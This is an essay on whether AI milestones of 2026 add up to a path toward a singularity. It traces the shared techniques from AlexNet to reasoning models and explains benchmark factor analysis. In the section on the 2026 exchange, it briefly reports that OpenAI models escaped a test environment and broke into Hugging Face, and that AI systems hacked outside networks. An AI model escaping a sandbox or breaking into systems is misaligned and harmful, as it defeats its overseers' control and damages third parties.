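# Do AI milestones add up to a path toward a singularity, or are they separate demonstrations made for gain?

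## What is being claimed, and by whom

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. For most of its history, the idea was discussed mainly by mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies began using the word to describe the present. They cited a series of milestones, meaning publicly announced results in which an AI system does something for the first time, such as solving an old problem in mathematics or breaking into another company's computers unaided. Critics answered that these are separate demonstrations, which companies choose and announce because they bring in money, customers and prestige.

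The two sides often talk past each other. The word has at least three meanings, and each side has packed several claims into one.

### Three meanings of the word

Live Science, in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, credits the concept of the singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann, in the 1950s. The argument behind it comes from another mathematician, I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human being at "all the intellectual activities" that people carry out. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

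This process is now called recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. The loop strictly requires only that the machine beat people at designing machines, which the word "all" in Good's definition guarantees. A system that excelled at AI research might start the loop even if it were very bad at manual work, but a system that proved theorems and could not do AI research would not.

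Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity". In *The coming technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) defined it by the limits of prediction, calling it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He described four ways it might happen. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent; a large computer network and its users might together do so; people might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman themselves; or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend on better hardware, and hardware had improved so steadily for decades that Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023.

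In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who did much to popularise the term "singularity", predicts dates by extrapolating the accelerating growth of computing and other technologies. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the two best-known dates as around 2029 for AI at human level and around 2045 for humans and computers essentially merging.

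Good described a mechanism, Vinge a limit on what people can foresee, and Kurzweil a trend that ends in a merger. Each calls for different evidence. Testing Good's version would require looking inside an AI laboratory to see how much of the work on the next model the current model does. Testing Vinge's would require a record of forecasts and how badly they failed. People could lose the ability to forecast AI while still doing all the research themselves, which would fit Vinge's version but not Good's.

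Kurzweil's version has a difficulty of its own. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any place on an exponential curve things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". Take a quantity that doubles every year. In every year, the coming year's gain equals the whole of the present level, and the level of ten years earlier is about a thousandth of today's. The feeling of standing at a critical moment is therefore the same in all years and is evidence of nothing. An exponential curve has no special point on it, so the date has to come from somewhere else, from a judgement about which level counts as human. (A steeper curve, one that runs off to infinity at a definite date, is possible if each improvement speeds the next strongly enough.)

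### The exchange of 2026

Elon Musk spoke first, saying on a podcast in early January that "we have entered the technological singularity". His AI company, xAI, was closing a $20 billion funding round at the time. LaPresse (2026) reported that he compared the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can turn back. By 31 January he had softened the claim to "just the very early stages of the singularity", in a post prompted by Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents write to one another (Fortune, 2026).

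On 19 May Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed the main presentation of Google's developer conference with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that the company had debated the ending. Unlike most of the others, he also defined the word, saying it "means the era that we're in". The claim can hardly be false on that definition. A week later, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He saw something more modest inside the laboratories, a "soft self-improvement" in which coding agents make engineers more productive.

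Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of a singularity before Sam Altman of OpenAI took up the subject. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, published on 23 July 2026, Huang called the fear that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and suggested that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". He described talk of a singularity as "all made up" in the same interview, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*.

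Two days later, on a podcast released on 25 July, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported the remark alongside that week's news that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days, Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" and pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside networks and settled open problems in mathematics. His post is the clearest example of the inference in dispute, that a list of separate firsts amounts to one large event.

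Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most careful version of the case. On 17 October he gave a lecture to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, and he published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). "The singularity is here", he said. Clark quoted Vinge's definition and concluded from it mainly that science as a whole, not only AI, will speed up in the coming years. Unlike most of the speakers, he also told his readers that he both narrates events in AI and helps cause them.

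On a podcast of 6 December, Altman said that "we are on the eve of the singularity". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports the sentence in full, with Altman's call for laboratories to agree on limits to how fast AI may improve itself. After a little over four months of further results, Altman had gone from placing us inside the singularity to placing us just before it. The December wording fits Good better, since Altman treats full recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an event still to come. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him on what might happen if "we push the button on full RSI".

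Altman did not define "singularity" on either occasion, so reporters did. ABC News explained it as the threshold at which the technology can improve itself, which is close to Good's idea. Stanciuc explained it as the point where change outruns people's ability to follow it, which is Vinge's idea. Readers of the two reports therefore got different accounts of what Altman was claiming. Sanders adds that the singularity has no agreed threshold that anyone could measure.

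The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in the summer with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He too complained mainly that none of the executives had said what they meant by the term, and he then considered the available meanings one at a time. He argued that technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off; the break-in at Hugging Face began as a drill that a person at OpenAI launched without the ordinary safeguards. People have not merged with machines either. To test whether Good's machine exists, Marcus took ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage and judged that current systems could do two at most.

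Marcus is right that nobody has met Kurzweil's definition, and his point about control is a fair answer to anyone who treats the Hugging Face episode as a runaway. But the test he applies to Good's argument is stricter than the argument requires. His ten tasks include writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, and a loop of self-improvement could start in a laboratory whose models write bad ones. His count also dates from the summer and needs updating as results come in. Marcus also mentions employers who cut staff in the name of AI and then quietly rehired, but this is evidence about offices, which may lag far behind laboratories. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* made the point that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the labs could take much longer to reach daily life.

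Marcus and Hassabis hardly disagree about where AI is heading. Marcus conceded that "foothills", Hassabis's word, "is safer", and that superintelligence may well arrive one day, though most likely not in this decade. Hassabis expects human-level AI around 2030.

### Five claims inside two positions

Those who see a single trajectory in the milestones may be asserting any of three things.

Clark's lecture mostly argues that separate milestones come from the same techniques and inputs, so progress in one predicts progress in others. His examples came from mathematics, biology and robotics, and he said "they all relate to the same underlying technology". He also described how models became better at attacking computer systems as they became better at writing code, because both skills draw on the same knowledge. If that pattern is general, a milestone in one field is evidence of progress in the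 others.

Coordination would mean that the people who produce milestones agree on them or take direction from someone, instead of working in parallel toward similar ends. None of the executives claims that the milestones are coordinated. The metaphor of a path suggests it, because it is easy to imagine somebody laying the path. But companies that hire from the same pool, read the same papers and buy the same chips will reach similar results at similar times without coordinating.

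The central claim behind the word "singularity" is that the milestones lead to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI research, the research improves AI, and the process maintains its pace without a matching increase in human effort. This claim is also the hardest to establish. In August, Axios reported that people still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, although some parts of the loop had begun to emerge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees "first stirrings" of self-improvement, a phrase that The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* repeats, but he thinks current systems cannot keep learning from their work.

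Each of these three claims could be true without the others. A general technique could spread through every science, improve them all once, and then produce no further gains. A single company could close the loop of AI improving AI without any agreement among rivals or any interest in biology or robotics.

The sceptical position contains two distinct claims. The first is that the milestones are isolated, each depending on its own data, effort and tricks, so that a success in mathematics does not help predict what comes next in medicine. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney come close to this view when they write that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. This unevenness does not prove that the milestones are isolated, because the same technique can help enormously with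 tasks where a computer can check the answer and hardly at all with kitchen work.

The other sceptical claim is that the milestones are made for gain. Speaking about the alarm over AI and cybersecurity at an investors' conference in September, Huang asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that Musk and the AI companies talk "nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna have long made a related charge about talk of conscious machines. Electrek (2026) interpreted a new claim by Musk about Tesla and AI as an attempt to link the carmaker, whose sales are falling, to enthusiasm for AI.

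All of this could be true and the trajectory could still be real. A proof can be correct even if a company announced it to sell subscriptions. People on either side may also stand to gain. Huang, who called the singularity made up, profits when customers buy more chips and governments regulate less. Yet *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he announced in September that he believes artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across all fields, has already arrived.

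Gain also matters because it influences what the public sees. If a company shows its successes but not the number of attempts, the selection effect means that a list of those successes will make AI look more reliable than it is. Similarly, Electrek's better evidence against Musk is his record. He predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't arrive. A run of missed dates is a reason to discount the next one, whatever the speaker's motive.

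Missed dates, however, count only against claims about speed, such as "AI will master new kinds of work by 2029" or "each step will come sooner than the last". They don't count against claims about direction, such as "AI will go on mastering new kinds of work". Altman made this distinction in December, when he said that the order of coming inventions is probably very unpredictable but "the trend seems certain at this point", and admitted to having no strong intuition about how quickly much smarter models could do things. Milestones are good evidence of direction, since a first is by definition something that had not happened before, but they are poor evidence of speed, since the date of a first depends on when somebody decided to try and when it suited them to announce it.

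### The same five claims in early aviation

Early aviation also had milestones, and some of them won cash prizes. On 25 July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel and won £1,000 from the *Daily Mail*. On 20 and 21 May 1927 Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris and won $25,000, which the hotel owner Raymond Orteig had first offered in 1919.

These flights were openly made for gain, and a sceptic in 1909 could rightly have called the crossing a stunt. The newspaper wanted readers, and Blériot, who was short of money, took orders for about a hundred of his monoplanes within months.

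Blériot's and Lindbergh's flights relied on shared technology, so they were not isolated stunts. Blériot steered by warping the wings, as the Wright brothers had. Lindbergh's engine was a Wright Whirlwind, and the two American crews who crossed the Atlantic in the six weeks after him, Clarence Chamberlin's and Richard Byrd's, also used Whirlwinds. A reliable light engine had made the crossing possible for all of them at about the same time. Orteig had set the goal and put up the money, but he directed nobody, and the rival crews had no agreement among themselves. So aviation had a shared cause and commercial motives, with little or no coordination.

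Aviation has kept advancing since the late 1950s, but airliners today fly no faster. Blériot averaged roughly 60 kilometres an hour, Lindbergh about 170, and the Boeing 707, which entered airline service in 1958, cruised at around 900. That is a fifteenfold rise in 49 years, or a doubling every twelve and a half years. Somebody who extended the curve from 1958 to 2026 would have expected airliners to fly at nearly 39,000 kilometres an hour, more than forty times their actual speed of about 900. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and fuel costs money. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, and no airline has replaced it. Those who had foreseen aviation's importance were still right, because it became an enormous industry and grew safer and cheaper by the decade.

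None of this predicts what AI will do, because Good's argument is about a machine that designs its successor, which an aeroplane does not do, however fast it is.

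## Which techniques passed from one milestone to the next

If AI's milestones have a shared cause, they should have techniques in common, as the Atlantic flights of 1927 had an engine in common. Looking for those techniques means examining each system's components and noting which ones the engineers reused.

Engineers can reuse a method by training a new system with it on a new problem, or they can reuse a model by giving the new problem to an existing system. If a method succeeds at Go, a chess program trained the same way will likely be strong too, but engineers still have to build it. A model that has just improved at algebra may already be better at programming, before anyone has checked.

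### Deep Blue and Watson

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. It searched many moves ahead, following each legal move and each reply, then scored the resulting positions and chose the move with the best result against the best defence. The computer had 480 purpose-built chess chips and examined 126 million positions a second on average in its longer searches against Kasparov (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). To score a position, a chip checked for about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on a file with no pawns in its way. People had written and weighted most of those patterns by hand. Grandmasters also prepared about 4,000 opening positions.

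Most of this was useless for anything but chess. The chips had a chessboard wired into them. Later chess programs kept the general design and grew much stronger over the next twenty years, but they still only played chess.

IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used almost none of Deep Blue's techniques. It broke a clue into parts, searched a stored library for several hundred candidate answers, scored each against the evidence, and pressed the buzzer if its confidence was high enough. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that the system used more than 100 techniques.

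They also report an experiment in which such work carried over poorly. IBM already had a question-answering program, built over six years, that got about 33% of the questions right in a standard research contest. After the team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!* clues, it got 13% right. An open-source rival fell from 45% in the contest, with the live web to search, to under 15% on the clues, although both tasks consist of factual questions in English. The researchers "ended up overhauling nearly everything", and by their account even published methods seldom worked as well outside the system they came from.

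Watson's new architecture transferred better to other tasks, since the team also ran it successfully on the old contest and had begun to adapt it for medicine. The medical business disappointed, and IBM sold much of it in 2022. None of the later milestones discussed here derives from Watson.

### From photographs to Go

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts to reduce the network's errors on examples. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters trained on more than a million labelled photographs. Its main component was convolution, which slides a small pattern detector across the whole picture, so a network that has learned to detect an ear in one corner can detect it anywhere. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the correct label was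 missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, but by this time researchers had more labelled pictures and graphics chips fast enough to train on them. Other researchers immediately copied the approach, since it required no specialist knowledge of the objects in the pictures.

Convolutional networks passed from image recognition to Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) cites their success with images and describes giving a similar network the Go board as a 19-by-19 image. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one on image recognition. The program, AlphaGo, began with a network that studied 30 million positions from human games until it could predict the expert's next move 57% of the time. A copy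 of that network then improved by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the outcome of its own attempts. It played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Another network learned to judge who was winning. AlphaGo used both kinds of network, for choosing moves and for judging positions, to guide a search method from earlier Go programs. It beat the European champion 5–0 and then, in March 2016, the top Korean player Lee Sedol 4–1.

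The next version dropped the human games, and the one after that dropped Go as well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero nothing but the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Its network takes a position and returns p, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the result. A search that starts from p looks ahead and arrives at better probabilities, π. The game ends with an actual result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

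(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the forecast towards what happened, and the rest pulls the network's instinct towards what it found by looking ahead. A better instinct makes the next search better, so the program always has a teacher slightly stronger than itself.

AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program in the tradition of Deep Blue, and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 text on games and reinforcement learning, describes AlphaZero as the first system to be both general and strong, and notes how surprising it was that one architecture suited three such different games.

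AlphaZero carried only a training method from one game to another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that beat Stockfish at chess could not play Go. Some people still concluded that the mental moves needed for Go might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds this a weak argument for a sudden leap, since people have invented many simple things and few of them produced one. Board games also suit the method unusually well because the rules are exact, each practice game takes very little compute, and the winner is always clear.

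### AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network for translating between languages. Its central operation, attention, updates each item in a sequence with information from every other item, weighted by its calculated relevance. Attention can therefore connect the first word of a page with the last, while a convolution combines only neighbouring items.

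Attention turned out to suit proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and two amino acids far apart on the chain may end up touching. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, in 2018, used a convolutional network to predict the distances between amino acids (*Before and after AlphaFold2*). For the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test on newly solved structures, DeepMind rebuilt the system around attention. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

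Besides attention, AlphaFold 2 borrowed two training methods. One, from the language model BERT, hides parts of the input and trains the network to fill them in. The other, adapted from image recognition, uses a trained network to label new examples, and a fresh network then learns from those labels as well as the original ones. But the team also added a great deal that was of no use outside biology and geometry. The network compares the protein with its relatives in other species, and it updates its estimates for three points at a time, because the distances between them have to be consistent.

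GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had hardly any specialised parts. It was a transformer with 175 billion parameters, trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in about 300 billion tokens of text. Users could show it two or three examples of a task, such as translating or answering trivia, and it would continue the pattern with no further training. This meant that the model itself now carried over from one task to another.

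### Scaling laws

OpenAI had a quantitative reason for building such a large model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes and recorded their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would have a loss of about 2.08.

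Loss fell with size along a smooth curve, a power law:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ a constant that depends on how the text is cut into tokens. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The amount of data and of computing power gave similar curves. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues could change its proportions by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect. A company could therefore estimate what a much larger model would gain before paying for it. Tom Brown, one of the authors, went on to lead the work on GPT-3, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the model's great size to the paper's advice to spend extra computing power mostly on parameters.

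That advice was wrong, or at least lopsided. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with both size and data in it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Shrinking one of these two terms helps little while the other stays large. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that network size and training data should grow in equal proportion.

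*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a public collection of web text and found A ≈ 521, B ≈ 1,488 and both exponents ≈ 0.353, with a floor E of about 1.87. Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By this formula, its avoidable loss is 0.048 for size plus 0.133 for data, or 0.181. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained with the same computing budget, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its avoidable loss is 0.078 plus 0.077, or 0.155. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes about a hundred times the computation and removes 56% of the remaining avoidable loss.

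Chinchilla is the best evidence here that a common training method improves many abilities together. Its builders changed only the balance between model size and training data, and it beat Gopher and GPT-3 across a wide range of tests. This is because the loss is an average over text that includes recipes, court rulings, French, computer code and arguments about football, so a network that lowers it usually has to get better at predicting many of these. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that models did worse on kinds of text absent from training by a roughly constant amount, but improved at the same rate as on the training text.

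The episode also shows that laboratories repeat one another's mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues list large models from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, AI21 Labs, OpenAI and DeepMind itself. Nearly all were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which was too little data for their size. Laboratories working in isolation would have made different mistakes.

A scaling law is only a curve fitted to measurements. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the slope differs between experimental settings, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's forecasts became less accurate further beyond the models it was fitted to. The pattern is not limited to one model design, though. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar exponents for models that fill in a whole passage over many steps, but these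 did best with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule prescribes. More important here, loss is an average over tokens, most of which are easy, so a model can lower its loss while still being unable to do something rare and difficult, such as a long proof.

### Reasoning models

Long proofs needed another technique, which was to train a language model by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way, in September 2024 but gave few details. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a training method in January 2025 along with its own model, R1.

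The simplest version of the recipe starts with an ordinary language model and a set of math and programming problems. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks them by comparing the final number with the known answer or running the code against tests. Training then makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Nobody shows the model how to reason. On a demanding American school contest, the share of problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71% during training.

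Language models are trained in much the same two stages as AlphaGo. AlphaGo's network first learned to imitate human players, then improved through training to win. A language model first learns to imitate billions of pages of text, then is trained to give correct answers. A supply of verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose success a program can check quickly, replaces the rules of Go.

Some of AlphaGo's techniques did not carry over to reasoning models. DeepSeek's researchers tried the tree search that AlphaGo and AlphaZero used, but dropped it because text branches in far more ways than chess and they could not train a good enough judge of half-finished solutions. Nobody repeated AlphaZero's most striking step, learning without human examples, and reasoning models still begin with human text. They inherited only the idea of rewarding checked outcomes and the scale of computing that made it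 effective.

### Two Mathematical Olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the world's best school pupils, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, and a solution has to be a full proof. AI systems attempted the problems in 2024 and 2025 using very different methods.

Google DeepMind used two systems for the 2024 contest, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Mathematicians first translated the problems by hand into formal language. For AlphaProof they used Lean, which lets a program check a proof line by line. AlphaProof combined a language model that proposed steps with the AlphaZero algorithm, which searched among those steps and learned from the proofs that Lean verified. It had been trained on millions of formal statements, which a version of Google's Gemini model had produced from ordinary mathematical problems. When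 AlphaProof had trouble solving a contest problem, it generated variations of the problem and trained on those too. AlphaGeometry 2 handled the geometry problem, using a language model to suggest extra points and lines and a hand-built logical engine to deduce what followed from them.

Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. The geometry problem took 19 seconds once it was in formal language. Some of the other proofs took up to three days, many times longer than a contestant gets. They solved neither problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

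A year later, Google DeepMind entered an advanced version of Gemini itself, in a mode called Deep Think. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contest's time limit. It solved all but the sixth problem, scoring 35 points, the minimum for gold. An experimental OpenAI reasoning model, also working in ordinary language, solved the same five problems and got the same score.

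| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think; an OpenAI reasoning model |
| Form of the problem | People translated it into formal language | The original wording |
| Who or what checked the proof | A program, step by step | Human graders, afterwards |
| Time | Seconds to three days | Contest time |
| Result | 4 of 6 problems, 28 points | 5 of 6 problems, 35 points each |

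The later systems no longer used the translator, the formal checker or the geometry engine. They kept a language model, reinforcement learning and heavy computation while solving each problem, which for Gemini included exploring several approaches in parallel. Two competing companies arrived at this combination within a year of the specialised result, and their systems got the same problems right and the same one wrong. This would be expected if they were converging on one method, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each mathematical success depends on its own set of techniques.

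Lean rejects a flawed proof with certainty, so AlphaProof could practise without supervision. Anyone training a model to write proofs in prose must find a less reliable way to check them. Gemini was also somewhat less general than the comparison suggests, because Google had trained this version on additional theorem-proving material and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. OpenAI's researchers said that they had relied on general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than a method made for the contest.

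The formal route continued that same summer, when the American start-up Harmonic reached gold level with proofs in Lean. Its system was also built around large language models trained with reinforcement learning. The laboratories checked proofs differently but otherwise used nearly the same techniques.

### Trees, moons and the bitter lesson

A sceptic can accept that techniques passed from one milestone to the next and still object to calling the milestones a path. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the mistake behind that word the first-step fallacy in the 1960s, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made it famous. The fallacy is to assume that early work lies on a continuum that ends in intelligence, so that any improvement, however small, counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress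 towards landing on the moon.

The comparison is better than it looks, because the monkey does get closer to the moon with every branch. But it has no method that works above the treetop, and measuring its height won't show this.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, updates the argument by quoting people who called Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 first steps towards something much larger. History supports her argument, because earlier methods produced real results at first but fell short of what people expected. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs made of rules that specialists had dictated, but these failed in situations their rules did not cover.

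Of Mitchell's three examples, Deep Blue and Watson still illustrate her point very well, but GPT-3 does not. Four years after her paper appeared, larger models of the same kind, with reinforcement learning added, were writing gold-level Olympiad proofs. This may not lead to general intelligence, but GPT-3 was clearly a step towards the next milestone. Mitchell did describe it as a matter of debate whether more layers and more data would be enough.

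*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, offers an explanation for why one method kept going when the others stopped. It argues that over seventy years the winning methods have been general ones that can make use of more computing power. In his account, researchers build in what they know about chess, phonemes, or the edges of objects, which helps for a while before the gains level off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and someone overtakes them with search and learning on a larger scale. The lesson is bitter because researchers like their own knowledge to matter.

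This answers Dreyfus by distinguishing a tree from a rocket. A method whose results improve with computing power can keep improving as long as computing power grows, while one that improves only when an expert adds another rule is limited by what the experts can add. The scaling laws, published a year after Sutton's essay, measured how much results improve with computing power.

Sutton's history is slightly oversimplified. He presents Deep Blue as a triumph of massive search over human understanding of chess. But Campbell and colleagues recall that after losing to Kasparov in 1996, they decided the search was good enough and spent most of the following year on the handwritten patterns, increasing their number from about 6,400 to over 8,000. They also more than doubled the number of chips, so the result of the rematch doesn't show which change won it. AlphaFold 2, which came after Sutton's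 essay, also fits his history poorly, because its designers built biology and geometry into the network and won by a wide margin.

Sutton can correctly reply that built-in knowledge always helps in the short run. This makes his claim difficult to refute, because any counterexample may later be overtaken by a more general method. Work on proteins has moved somewhat in his direction. AlphaFold 3, in 2024, had a simpler design with less built-in geometry, and it handled DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* describes that range as unique at the time.

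The economist Brad DeLong (2025) raises a more useful objection, about scope, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*. He accepts that computation plus general methods keeps outperforming other approaches, but asks on which problems. The milestones suggest that it does so where feedback is plentiful, because more computing power allows more attempts but learning also requires a way to tell which attempts were good. Every success of learning at scale had such feedback: labelled photographs, the result of a game, protein structures measured in laboratories, the next word on the page, or a test that code must pass.

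Sorted by what they passed on, the milestones divide as follows.

| Milestone | What its builders reused | What later milestones took from it | Better described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Search from earlier chess machines | Almost nothing | First-step fallacy |
| Watson, 2011 | Over 100 language techniques | Almost nothing | First-step fallacy |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Convolutional networks | Large networks trained on graphics chips | Bitter lesson |
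| AlphaGo and AlphaZero, 2016–17 | Image-recognition networks, Go search | Learning from checked outcomes at scale | Bitter lesson |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Attention, training by filling gaps | Mainly later protein models | Some of each |
| GPT-3, 2020 | The transformer, scaling laws | The starting point for reasoning models | Bitter lesson |
| Reasoning models, from 2024 | Language models, reinforcement learning | The Olympiad systems of 2025 | Bitter lesson, where answers can be checked |

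AI milestones have shared a technical basis since about 2012. The techniques behind Deep Blue and Watson did not carry over into today's systems. From AlexNet onwards, the systems' designs document the connections between milestones, and since GPT-3 those connections have increasingly run through a single model.

Dreyfus's warning still applies to future progress. I. J. Good's argument needs a machine that can do AI research, and only part of that work resembles solving Olympiad problems. It is possible to verify that a piece of code runs faster, but the choice of which experiment should get a month of a laboratory's computing power can't be verified, or can be verified only late and at great expense. A method that improves quickly where answers are easy to check might slow down on such choices, and we couldn't predict that from how fast it has improved so far.

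## Whether test scores rise together

Shared techniques make it plausible that progress in one field predicts progress in others, but this has to be checked against results. If the milestones have a shared cause, a model that beats its rivals at mathematics should usually beat them at programming and legal questions too. Its rank in mathematics should be a poor guide to its other ranks if each ability depends on its own data and tricks.

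In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, *g* or general intelligence, influenced all the scores. Researchers now apply his method to AI models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. They are looking for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores.

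### From a table of scores to one number

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that scores on the two benchmarks rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The variance of that sum is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Dividing it by the number of benchmarks gives the share of the total variation that one number per model can reproduce.

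Suppose models' scores on benchmarks in law, mathematics and programming correlate at 0.8 for each pair. Every row of the correlation table then contains a 1 and two 0.8s, so the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. This means a single number per model can account for 2.6 / 3, or 87%, of the variation in standardized scores, which looks like strong evidence of a common ability.

But suppose also that each benchmark correlates at about 0.82 with the models' release dates. The correlation that remains between two benchmarks after removing the effect of date is

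(r − d²) / (1 − d²) = (0.80 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.4,

where r is the correlation between the benchmarks and d the correlation of each with date. The largest eigenvalue falls to 1.8 and the share to 60%.

Even 60% is less than it seems, because three unrelated benchmarks would give 33%, and K benchmarks can never give less than 1/K. Date alone can also produce a high share. If the three benchmarks were related only through their correlation of 0.82 with date, they would correlate with one another at 0.67, and the share would be 78%. If one set of benchmarks gave 87% because the models' abilities were linked, and another gave 78% only because scores rose with date, a reader couldn't tell the two cases apart from those figures.

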